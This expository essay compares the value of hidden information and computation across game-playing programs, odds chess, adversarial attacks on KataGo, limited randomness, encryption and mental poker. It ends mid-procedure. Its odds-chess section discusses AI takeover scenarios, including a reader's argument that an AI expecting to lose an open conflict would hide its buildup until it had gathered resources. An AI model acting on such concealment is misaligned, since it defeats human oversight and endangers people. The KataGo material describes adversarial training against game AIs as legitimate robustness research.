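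In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Players remarked that its pieces were hard to read and that it seemed unnaturally lucky, always having the right piece in the right place. Better inference can look like luck to an opponent, even though Ataraxos had no more information about Niemeijer's pieces than he had about its pieces.

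An earlier program, DeepNash, required far more computation. Google DeepMind presented it in 2022, after it had won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left that site by then and that its opponents did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

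| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Games played in training | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Results at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The better method accounts for only part of the difference in cost. Ataraxos also trained on newer chips, and its builders wrote an unusually fast simulator of the game. They had to estimate DeepNash's cost from a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took. The number of games is a better guide because it doesn't depend on hardware speed. DeepNash played about 34 times as many games as Ataraxos.

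This still doesn't tell us how much computation a better method can replace, because DeepNash never became as strong as Ataraxos, and nobody knows how many more games it would have needed to catch up. The two programs have not played each other. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

### Letting one program see everything

None of these results shows how much seeing the hidden pieces would help a player. To measure that, researchers could have two copies of a program play each other and let only one see the whole board. Neither team reports doing this with Obscuro or Ataraxos, but others have run similar experiments in different games.

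The mahjong program Suphx had such a copy. In mahjong, each player holds 13 tiles that the other three cannot see, and everyone draws from a wall of face-down tiles. According to *Suphx* (2020), the researchers first trained an "oracle" that could see all of these tiles. They then hid more and more of the extra information at random until the program was playing by the normal rules. This produced a stronger player than training without the oracle. The researchers say the oracle was so much stronger than a normal player that a normal program could not learn by copying it, but they left it out of their tests, so the size of its advantage is unknown.

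*Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse, 2012) compared programs that could see everything with programs that could not. All of them chose moves by simulating 10,000 continuations. In a board game similar to Stratego, based on *The Lord of the Rings*, the program that could see the hidden pieces won by a large margin. Splitting its simulations among ten separate searches kept it from looking as far ahead, but it still had an advantage when playing one of the two sides. When playing the other side, which needs longer plans, it was only about as good as a program that saw less but searched more deeply.

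The value of seeing everything varied widely between games. In a version of tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, where neither player can see the other's marks, the all-seeing programs played 37,880 games without a loss. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, seeing the other players' cards made little difference, even though Sokota and colleagues count more than 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> possible deals. The number of hidden arrangements affects how hard a game is to compute, but it is a poor guide to how much a player would gain by learning the actual arrangement. As in Howard's bidding example, the gain depends on whether the information would change the player's decisions.

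An experiment with the Italian card game Scopone comes closest to comparing the value of information with that of computing power. *Traditional Wisdom and Monte Carlo Tree Search Face-to-Face* (2018) reports matches between a program that saw all the cards and ran 1,000 simulations per move and a fair program that couldn't see the hidden cards but ran 4,000. Averaged over both seating positions, the program that saw all the cards won 77% of the games and lost 12%. With 32,000 simulations, which took about 20 seconds per move, the fair program still won only 13% and lost 78%. The extra simulations did help against an opponent that couldn't see the hidden cards either, as the fair program with 32,000 simulations beat the version with 4,000 by 46% to 40%.

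Even this experiment doesn't fully isolate the value of information. A fair program has to spread its simulations over many possible deals, so it analyzes the real one less thoroughly. As Cowling and colleagues describe, the all-seeing programs assume that their opponents can also see everything, so they miss chances to exploit an opponent's ignorance. All of these programs were also far from equilibrium play, so the margins may not apply to experts.

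Contests between people and programs can unintentionally give one side extra information. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the parts of the map near their own units. AlphaStar couldn't see areas hidden from its units, but it received details of everything they could see across the whole map at once. A human sees one screen of detail at a time, plus a small overview map, and has to decide where to look. The 10–0 result therefore reflected both AlphaStar's skill and its wider view. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move its view around as a person does, and one of the two professionals beat it in a live game. That loss doesn't show how much the wider view had mattered, because it was a single game and the new version had trained for less time. In DeepMind's own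 ratings, the restricted version was almost as strong as the original, which suggests that the wider view was not the main reason for the wins. Later in 2019, another version with a restricted view reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league.

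## Chess at piece odds and beaten Go programs: knowing how the opponent plays

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, but one can know more than the other about how their opponent plays, especially the mistakes that opponent tends to make. This knowledge would not help against a perfect player, but people and programs both fall well short of perfect play. In chess, programs that expect human mistakes have beaten grandmasters after starting a rook down. In Go, a program that loses to amateurs has repeatedly beaten one that is stronger than any professional.

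### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players can even out a mismatch by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In the 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds to find out how much extra material an ordinary player needs to beat the chess program Stockfish. He put his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3550. With equal material, that gap implies he would win about one game in 1.3 million.

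| Missing from Stockfish's side | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | Lost only 1 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | About 50 | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more |
| Knight | A few | All losses |

His main strategy was to exchange pieces. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points of material. Without its queen, Stockfish had 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 points against 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50% and gives the program fewer pieces to set traps with. The extra rook was harder to use because it starts in a corner and usually matters late in the game. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

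titotal concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can outweigh any advantage in intelligence. He was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity's chances against a superhuman AI to an amateur's chances against a chess grandmaster. An amateur can beat a grandmaster, titotal replied, if the amateur has an extra queen.

Stockfish had only a second per move in these games, but titotal still won easily at queen odds when he gave it longer. He wrote that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at giving odds, because the grandmaster could choose traps that titotal in particular would find difficult.

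Ordinary chess programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. A program that starts a queen down loses against the best replies whatever it plays, so this assumption gives it little basis for choosing between moves. Suppose players of the opponent's strength go on to win 95% of the time after the program exchanges pieces, but only 60% of the time after it instead retreats a knight to a poor square, which keeps the position complicated. Both moves lose against a perfect opponent, and the retreat may lose sooner. To choose the retreat, the program needs a model of how people of that strength tend to play.

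### Programs that expect mistakes

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself. In November 2023 its developers put a version online that gives knight odds to any challenger (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, 2023). That version used a setting called Contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as though its opponent were weaker. The setting helped the program play sensible openings and avoid forced exchanges. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows the program retreating a knight to avoid an exchange and choosing strange pawn formations that few people have practiced against.

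Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing. The network that evaluates positions had learned from ordinary games, and with a bishop gone it often evaluated the position as if the bishop were still there, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Volunteers therefore trained new networks on odds games. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes these as knight-odds games between the Contempt version and a program that imitated strong human players. Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025) puts the number of training games at about 200,000. AlphaZero, the program whose methods Leela copied, had needed 44 million games to master ordinary chess.

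Joshi then changed how the program searches. Ordinary search in Leela examines one new position at a time and gives more of its attention to moves that have turned out well for whoever is to move. It does this for the opponent's moves too, so the longer it runs, the better the replies it expects. Search-contempt, Joshi's method, stops this improvement on the opponent's side. After a small number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it fixes the proportions in which it has tried each reply and keeps to them from then on. The estimated value of such a position is then roughly

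$$V = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\,V_a$$

where *n* is the number of visits before the proportions were fixed, *n<sub>a</sub>* the number that went to reply *a*, and *V<sub>a</sub>* the program's expected score after that reply.

Suppose the program can set a trap in which the opponent loses by capturing a piece and wins by declining. In its first ten visits, the search tries the capture seven times because it looks natural. An ordinary search soon finds that the capture is a mistake, moves nearly all its later visits to the other reply, and values the trap at close to zero. Search-contempt keeps the seven-to-three split and values the trap at 0.7, while still searching the program's own moves as deeply as time allows.

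Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program did worse with 20,000 positions per move than with 800, because the extra calculation went into finding replies that this opponent would have missed. With search-contempt, the same increase raised its share of wins by 24 percentage points. The value of more computation therefore depended on how accurate the program's assumptions about its opponent were. The opponent in this test never changed, but Joshi reports that search-contempt also added about 150 Elo points against people online.

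### Results by handicap, rating and time

*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published by Leela Chess Zero in December 2025, reports the project's most careful test so far. Nineteen strong players at a chess club played the program at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Wins and draws earned cash prizes, and the organizers ruled out cheating. The report also gives results for much faster games at rook odds against some of the world's best players. The table adds an earlier match that Marcogio9 describes.

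| Missing from the program's side | Time for the human player | Opponents | Program's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds per move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
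| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Lower-rated players | 1, 3, 1 |

The project estimates that in games at classical speed, an opponent would need a rating of about 2400, the level of an international master, for an even match at rook odds. At knight odds, the opponent would need a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

More thinking time helps the human players a great deal. The program's results at rook odds correspond to a rating of 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. It played at about the same speed in both, so most of the difference of nearly 600 points probably comes from the extra time its opponents had. Over a 60-move game they had 120 minutes instead of 5, or 24 times as long, so the program's rating fell by about 130 points for each doubling of their time. This estimate is rough because the two groups of opponents were different.

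An earlier match shows how little a larger handicap can help at fast speeds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project and runs the programs on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and expected rook odds to make more of a difference. Nakamura lost that match too, 9.5–4.5.

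In early 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games when the program started without its queen and the opponent without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that titled players played more than 400 games, with three minutes each plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players in the world, finished ahead, 20–14. The next best challenger lost 32–25. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move helped people considerably.

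Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped him. People can learn the program's habits, but the program can't yet learn an individual player's habits, because it learned from a model of human play in general. Gillen, who collected online results by handicap, rating and time limit in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suggests that a version could study a particular opponent's past games and predict that person's mistakes.

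Gillen's figures cover 14 handicaps, from two knights up to a queen and both rooks, but they probably overstate the program's strength. People tend to stop or choose a harder setting once they start winning, but often carry on if they keep losing. Many opponents also copy the program's fast pace and play worse than usual. One reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and the program always accepts a rematch. One user who had played more than a thousand games also distorted the results for one rating group. Gillen guesses that these effects inflate his estimates of the program's rating by a couple of hundred points.

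The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems but had others. Of the 17 players at rook odds, 12 were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings. Weaker players also tended to accept early draws by repetition, which the program allows when the opening has gone badly for it. Both effects would make the program look weaker than it is.

### How much of titotal's conclusion survives

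titotal's results at queen odds would probably not hold against these programs. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimated that the queen-odds version played at about 1800 on the website's scale in games of moderate length. titotal's rating on that scale was 1600, so he could have expected to score about 24%, compared with about 90% against Stockfish. By the end of 2025, a player needed nearly the strength of an international master to break even at queen odds in fast games.

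His experiment therefore measured what a queen is worth against a program that wasn't designed to play without one. It couldn't show how much a very strong player can do without a queen. Stockfish had more than enough computing power, but it lacked both a network that could evaluate such unusual positions and a model of its opponent's mistakes. The evidence doesn't clearly show which mattered more, because the odds networks supplied some of both. Joshi's comparison shows that the model of the opponent has a large effect by itself, since both kinds of search played the same queen-odds game.

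The more general claim, that a large enough advantage decides the game, is still true. In the extreme case, a player with only a king cannot give checkmate. Five players in Jerusalem won with an extra rook, and Xiong finished ahead when the program had given up a queen for a knight. One of Gillen's readers, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess, won after about nine attempts when the program started without its bishops and knights.

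A player with a winning position who makes no serious mistakes will win, however much the program knows about human play. Lichess, the website that hosts the games, gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's evaluations. The players in Jerusalem who won at rook odds made almost no mistakes and all scored at least 97%, while some players who scored 90% to 92% lost.

A handicap is also worth more rating points when the player who receives it is good enough to keep the extra material. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is near international master level, but perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, who often give away pieces anyway.

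### What odds chess says about superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use odds chess to explain what they mean by intelligence. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, they imagine a game against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. He would probably win even after giving up a rook, unless his opponent was a chess master. In their account, being smarter at chess means being able to win with fewer resources, and the number of pieces Carlsen must give up for an even game measures how much smarter he is.

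titotal accepts the same trade-off, so the dispute is about its terms. He thinks humanity could begin a conflict with a dangerous AI holding such a large advantage in resources that the AI's intelligence would not save it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people tend to underestimate how much intelligence can make up for. Leela's results support them on one point. A judgment that some advantage is decisive can be badly wrong if it rests on experience with opponents who didn't know how to overcome it. But the results cannot tell us which advantages would be decisive outside chess.

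titotal himself says that his experiment reveals very little about this. He lists several features of the real world that should favor the more intelligent side, including secrets, new technology, betrayal and a far larger choice of strategies. On the other side, the imbalance in resources could also be much greater than a queen. An AI discovered early might face all the world's militaries while still depending on people for electricity and computers.

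One of his readers objected that this assumes people would discover the AI in time. Chess players know from the first move that they are in a contest, who the opponent is and what each side has, so neither can build up an army in secret. An AI that expected to lose an open conflict would have good reason to avoid one until it had gathered more resources.

Leela also had advantages that an AI in a real conflict might lack. Its developers could generate hundreds of thousands of practice games against imitations of human players, with fixed rules and a clear result each time. An AI could learn a lot about people from records of their behavior, but it could rehearse a conflict with humanity only in simulation, if at all, and the value of that would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

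Yudkowsky draws a related distinction in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a fictional dialogue in which a visiting chess master tells a much weaker player that the player could surely teach him many things, but nothing about chess. The master explains that chess, unlike the world, is small enough for one player to be better at all of it. Yudkowsky uses the story as a whole to argue that minds far more capable than ours are possible. But the master's remark also gives a reason to doubt that a gap in chess ability is a good model of a gap in general ability, since the weaker side in a real conflict will usually know some things that the stronger side doesn't.

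Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that if Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, that player should suspect their own analysis. They call Carlsen "efficient" relative to such a player, meaning that he may make mistakes but the weaker player cannot predict them. They apply the same idea to Stockfish and to a future superintelligence. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, turned out to be an exception.

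### How a weak player beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and improves on the network's judgments by searching ahead.

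Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. They gave it what they call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the resulting moves and winning chances, but not the numbers inside the network. During games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

A normal Go program learns by playing against itself. The adversary instead played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn, and trained only on its own side of those games. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started by playing randomly, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo that did not search, then moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

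The first adversary exploited the rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on the official count. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while doing so could still affect the result, then trained another adversary.

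The new adversary won by a different method. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often changes this estimate only one move before losing the ring. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Searching longer helped KataGo surprisingly little. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human player, the adversary won 97% of games. The adversary won 82% when KataGo examined a million positions and 72% when it examined 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary examined 600 positions per move, about one for every 17,000 in KataGo's 10-million-position searches, and did no better when it searched more. Nearly all the computation behind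 its wins had gone into finding KataGo's weakness beforehand.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. As in rock, paper, scissors, it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even human amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's high rating reflects its average results against ordinary opponents and does not measure how exploitable it is.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against one of the top-ranked KataGo programs on a public Go website. He even won after giving the program, a far stronger player, nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that handicap would beat virtually any opponent. Other people have since used the same attack against several programs.

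### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a later version that examined only 32 positions per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved versions, and it learned a slightly different form of the attack that won 47% of games against KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

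In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024, final version 2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested KataGo's later versions and two other defenses. For one defense, they trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small neighboring areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They thought the original design's focus on local patterns might make it misjudge large rings.

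| Version of the Go program | Positions it examined per move | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| With ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| With ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| With ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
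| With a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary using this trick won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

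The defenses had some effect. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already met. A new adversary from outside these rounds won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but additional computing power reduced this to 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The final adversary from the nine rounds, which had trained for longer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. Finding new attacks had taken 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

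The variations on the ring attack look much alike to a person, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them. KataGo seems to learn each variation separately. Since the vision transformer failed in the same way, Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself will not learn to punish a mistake that all the copies share, so it may never learn to recognize it.

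In training games, Joshi's search method, search-contempt, looks for positions that the program judges wrongly at first and correctly after more search. One of Joshi's examples is a chess position that the network rated as almost exactly even but was close to lost. Training on many such positions might remove weaknesses like KataGo's before an opponent finds them, but Joshi has not tested this.

### Information or a flaw in reasoning

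The adversary benefited greatly from information that KataGo's other opponents lacked. When Wang and colleagues tried it, without further training, against two other very strong Go programs, it won 6% of games against one and 3.5% against the other, compared with 97% against KataGo. Human players later showed that the other two programs had the same weakness, but the adversary had learned to predict only KataGo's moves.

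This information was valuable only because KataGo's reasoning was flawed. A perfect Go player could publish its entire strategy without giving an opponent any way to exploit it. The uninformed player in the clairvoyance game loses even with perfect play, because he lacks a fact that he cannot work out. KataGo had all the facts it needed, because whether a ring of stones can be captured follows from the rules and the visible board. Any uncertainty about this was therefore logical, and KataGo was nearly certain of the wrong answer.

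The adversary's information also came from computation. Anyone with a copy of KataGo had everything needed to discover its weakness, but nobody is known to have exploited it in the years after its release in 2019, although many professionals and amateurs studied with the program. Finding the weakness took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for more than 2,000 days, with the work spread over many machines. Pelrine could then exploit it using only his own skill. The result of a long computation can therefore become information that other people can use with little computation of their own.

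More computing power for KataGo made the adversary win less often but didn't fix the flaw, while a small change in its training let it defeat that particular adversary completely. This suggests that KataGo mainly lacked a better method for judging rings. Odds chess is similar, but there the program exploits people, using information about the mistakes they tend to make. People lose because they cannot calculate well enough to avoid these mistakes. With more time to think, they make fewer of them, and the program's information becomes less useful.

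The Go results also limit what Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of efficiency can support. KataGo was far stronger than Pelrine on average, yet once he knew the trick, he could predict one of its mistakes many moves in advance. So a large gap in average strength doesn't guarantee that the stronger player's mistakes are unpredictable. But Wang and colleagues needed a copy of KataGo that they could play against as often as they liked to find this mistake, and people facing a superintelligence might not have one.

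The adversary also benefited because KataGo does not learn between games. Unlike the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's repeated games, an opponent of KataGo does not need to hold back and can use the same trick in every game until someone retrains the program. A human who had lost a ring this way would probably be more careful the next time. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updated itself while its opponents were still looking for weaknesses might be harder to exploit, but they did not build one.

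## Coin flips, secret keys and poker without a dealer

KataGo lost because its opponents could learn to predict its moves. In matching pennies, a player can make prediction impossible. Two players each show a coin at the same time, heads or tails up. One wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. Like someone who plays rock-paper-scissors at random, a player who tosses a fair coin each time and shows the result breaks even on average, however well the opponent reasons.

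People who try to act randomly without a coin tend to switch sides too often, because long runs of heads or tails don't look random to them. Against someone who switches 60% of the time, an opponent who always expects a switch wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 40, for a gain of 20 pennies. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played this kind of game by looking for patterns in a person's past choices. Both machines won more rounds than they lost against human players.

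### How many tosses a player needs

To be completely safe, a player needs a fresh coin toss for every round. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), Hubáček, Naor and Ullman extended work by Budinich and Fortnow and measured how much a player with fewer tosses can lose. If the player's strategy contains a fraction *ε* less randomness than one toss per round, an opponent who knows the strategy and has unlimited computing power can win at least *ε* pennies per round on average.

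Suppose a player tosses a coin 20 times before the game and uses a formula to turn the results into 1,000 moves. The formula can produce only 2<sup>20</sup> sequences of moves, or about a million. An opponent who knows the formula can list them all and cross out those that don't fit the moves so far. If each round eliminates about half the list, one sequence remains after about 20 rounds, and the opponent wins the other 980 or so.

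With 128 tosses instead of 20, the list would have more than 10<sup>38</sup> entries, and no existing computer could go through it. The player is then safe in practice if the opponent has no quicker way to predict the formula's output. Cryptographers call a formula with this property a pseudorandom generator. They have proved that such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one-way, since factoring the product is hard for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

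If one-way functions don't exist, the formula can fail even against an opponent with realistic computing power. Hubáček and colleagues prove that such an opponent could then profit in any repeated two-player zero-sum game that requires randomizing, if the player's supply of coin tosses grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The guaranteed profit is small. In their proof, the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy while running a learning algorithm on the player's moves, then uses the resulting prediction in a single round. They leave open whether the opponent could keep winning at a steady rate.

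Players whose interests partly coincide may need far less randomness. In one of the paper's examples, two players can earn 3 each per round by cooperating, and either can get 6 once by cheating. They cooperate in every round but the last, because any cheating would be punished for the rest of the game. Each player tosses a coin only in the last round, so one toss each is enough however long they play.

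### How much larger a machine must be to gain

An opponent may also lack the memory to exploit a pattern. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991; published in the Journal of Economic Theory in 1993), Ben-Porath asked how much more memory one player needs to profit from the other's limits. The players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's current state determines its move, and that state and the opponent's move determine its next state. A machine with two states could, for example, show heads until it loses, then tails until it loses again. Before the game, each player chooses a machine, possibly at random. The machines then play forever, and each player's payoff is the long-run average.

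Let the smaller machine have *n* states and the larger one *Q*(*n*). Ben-Porath proved that, in any two-player zero-sum game, the larger machine's advantage vanishes as *n* grows if

$$\frac{\ln Q(n)}{n} \to 0$$

A machine with *n*<sup>2</sup> states, or even *n*<sup>100</sup>, therefore gains nothing in the limit. A machine can keep an advantage only if its size grows exponentially with *n*.

In matching pennies, the smaller player can protect itself by tossing a coin *n* times and choosing a machine that repeats those *n* moves forever. To exploit the repetition, the larger machine must store the moves from one pass to the next, and its only memory is its current state. If *n* is 1,000, a machine with *n*<sup>3</sup> states, or a billion, can store only about 30 bits. A complete record of the tosses takes 1,000 bits, which would require 2<sup>1000</sup> states, a number with 302 digits.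 A partial record might still help the larger machine, but if it is limited to *n*<sup>3</sup> states, the gain shrinks toward zero as *n* increases.

A large enough machine wins almost every round. Ben-Porath's version works through a list of every machine the opponent could be using. It plays the best reply to the first one until it loses a round, which rules that machine out, then moves on to the next. For an opponent with 10 states, the list has about 10<sup>24</sup> entries.

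*Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) shortens the list for matching pennies. The larger machine only has to predict its opponent's moves while the opponent is losing, and machines with up to 10 states can produce fewer than 41,000 patterns of such moves. Makarov proves that a machine needs at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> times some fixed power of *n* states to win all but a finite number of rounds against every *n*-state machine, and that no machine with substantially fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> states can do this.

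The advantage begins below 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. Neyman and Spencer (2008) show in *Complexity and Effective Prediction* that a machine with about 1.999<sup>*n*</sup> states already wins nearly every round on average. They leave open how much a machine gains at much smaller exponential sizes, and they don't establish how long the larger machine needs before it starts winning, which would matter in any game that ends.

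These sizes measure the memory a player needs to carry out a strategy. Ben-Porath assumes that players can consider every strategy within their size limit, which leaves out the computing power a real player would also need to find a good one.

### Messages that no computation can read

Randomness can protect a message just as it protects a player in matching pennies. In the one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a secret key of random bits as long as the message. The sender flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The receiver uses the same key to flip those bits back. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101.

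An eavesdropper who intercepts 1101 can try all 16 possible keys, but each gives a different message.

| Key | Message it would reveal |
|---|---|
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 1000 | 0101 |
| 0110 | 1011 (the real message) |
| 0010 | 1111 |

The other 12 keys give the other 12 four-bit messages. Since all the keys are equally likely, the intercepted text gives no reason to favor any message over another. If the eavesdropper thought beforehand that 1011 had a 30% chance of being the message, that is still the right estimate. Shannon, who published the proof in 1949, called this perfect secrecy. Even with unlimited computing power, the eavesdropper could only list all the four-bit messages, which doesn't require the intercepted text.

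The pad uses up one random bit for each bit of the message, and reusing the key destroys the protection. If the sender encrypts a second message, 0010, with the same key, the result is 0100. By comparing 1101 with 0100, the eavesdropper learns where the two messages differ, which reduces the possible pairs of messages from 256 to 16. With longer messages in an ordinary language, often only one pair makes sense. In the 1940s, the Soviet Union issued some pages of its pads twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read part of its secret traffic.

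### Messages that are only too costly to read

Most modern encryption uses a formula to stretch a short key, often 128 bits, into a long one. Once a message is more than a few dozen letters long, almost certainly only one key turns it back into readable text, and the others give gibberish. An eavesdropper then has enough information to determine the message but lacks the computing power to find it, so the uncertainty is logical instead of factual.

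There are 2<sup>128</sup> possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take

$$\frac{3.4\times10^{38}}{10^{18}} = 3.4\times10^{20}\ \text{seconds}$$

to try them all, which is about 11 trillion years, or nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average it would find the right key after half that time. A machine a thousand times faster would still need 11 billion years, and the users could cancel out that improvement by adding 10 bits to the key.

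Secrets protected by short keys can be exposed as computers get faster. The United States government's standard cipher from the 1970s used 56-bit keys. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one of these keys in 56 hours. The imaginary machine above would try all of them in less than a tenth of a second. Trying every key is only the simplest attack, and nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break the ciphers now in use.

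### Poker over the telephone

Whether people can play poker without cards or a dealer depends on the difference between the two kinds of secret. *Poker Protocols* (Fortune and Merritt, 1985) says that the physicists Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg tried it with friends on a skiing holiday in 1933, with each player announcing an imaginary hand. Heisenberg reported that the game was not a success.

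The computer scientist Robert Floyd later raised the problem again, and *Mental Poker* (Shamir, Rivest and Adleman, 1979) defined it precisely. Two players, Alice and Bob, can communicate only by sending messages, and either may cheat. The deal must be random and must never give both players the same card. Each player must know their own hand but learn nothing about the other's, except that it contains none of their own cards. After the game, each must be able to check that the other played fairly.

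Shamir and colleagues first prove that this is impossible if the players have unlimited computing power. Suppose the deck has three cards, X, Y and Z, and each player gets one. After the deal, consider which cards Alice could hold, given the messages that she and Bob have exchanged:

- If the messages fit only one card, Bob can work out what she has.
- If they fit all three, Bob cannot safely hold any card, because Alice might have the same one.
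- They must therefore fit exactly two.

The same argument applies to Bob's card. But two sets of two cards chosen from three must share a card, so the same messages could leave both players holding that card. A fair deal is therefore impossible, and the argument extends to full decks and larger hands.

The paper then describes a method for a fair deal. The impossibility proof assumes that if the messages fit only one hand, the other player knows that hand. But a player with limited computing power may have all the information needed to determine the hand and still be unable to work it out in a reasonable time.

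### Dealing three cards

The method uses encryption that can be applied and removed in any order. If Alice and Bob have both encrypted a card, either of them can remove their own encryption first. Michael Rabin, another computer scientist, compared this to a box with two padlocks, where each owner can remove their own padlock without opening the other.

Shamir and colleagues suggest encrypting a card by raising its number to a secret power and taking the remainder after division by a large prime. In a small example, the prime is 23 and the cards are the numbers 2, 3 and 5. Bob encrypts with the secret power 3 and decrypts with the power 15. Alice encrypts with the secret power 5 and decrypts with the power 9.

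1. Bob encrypts the three cards. The card 2 becomes 8, 3 becomes 4 (because 3<sup>3</sup> is 27, which leaves 4), and 5 becomes 10. He shuffles the results and sends them to Alice.
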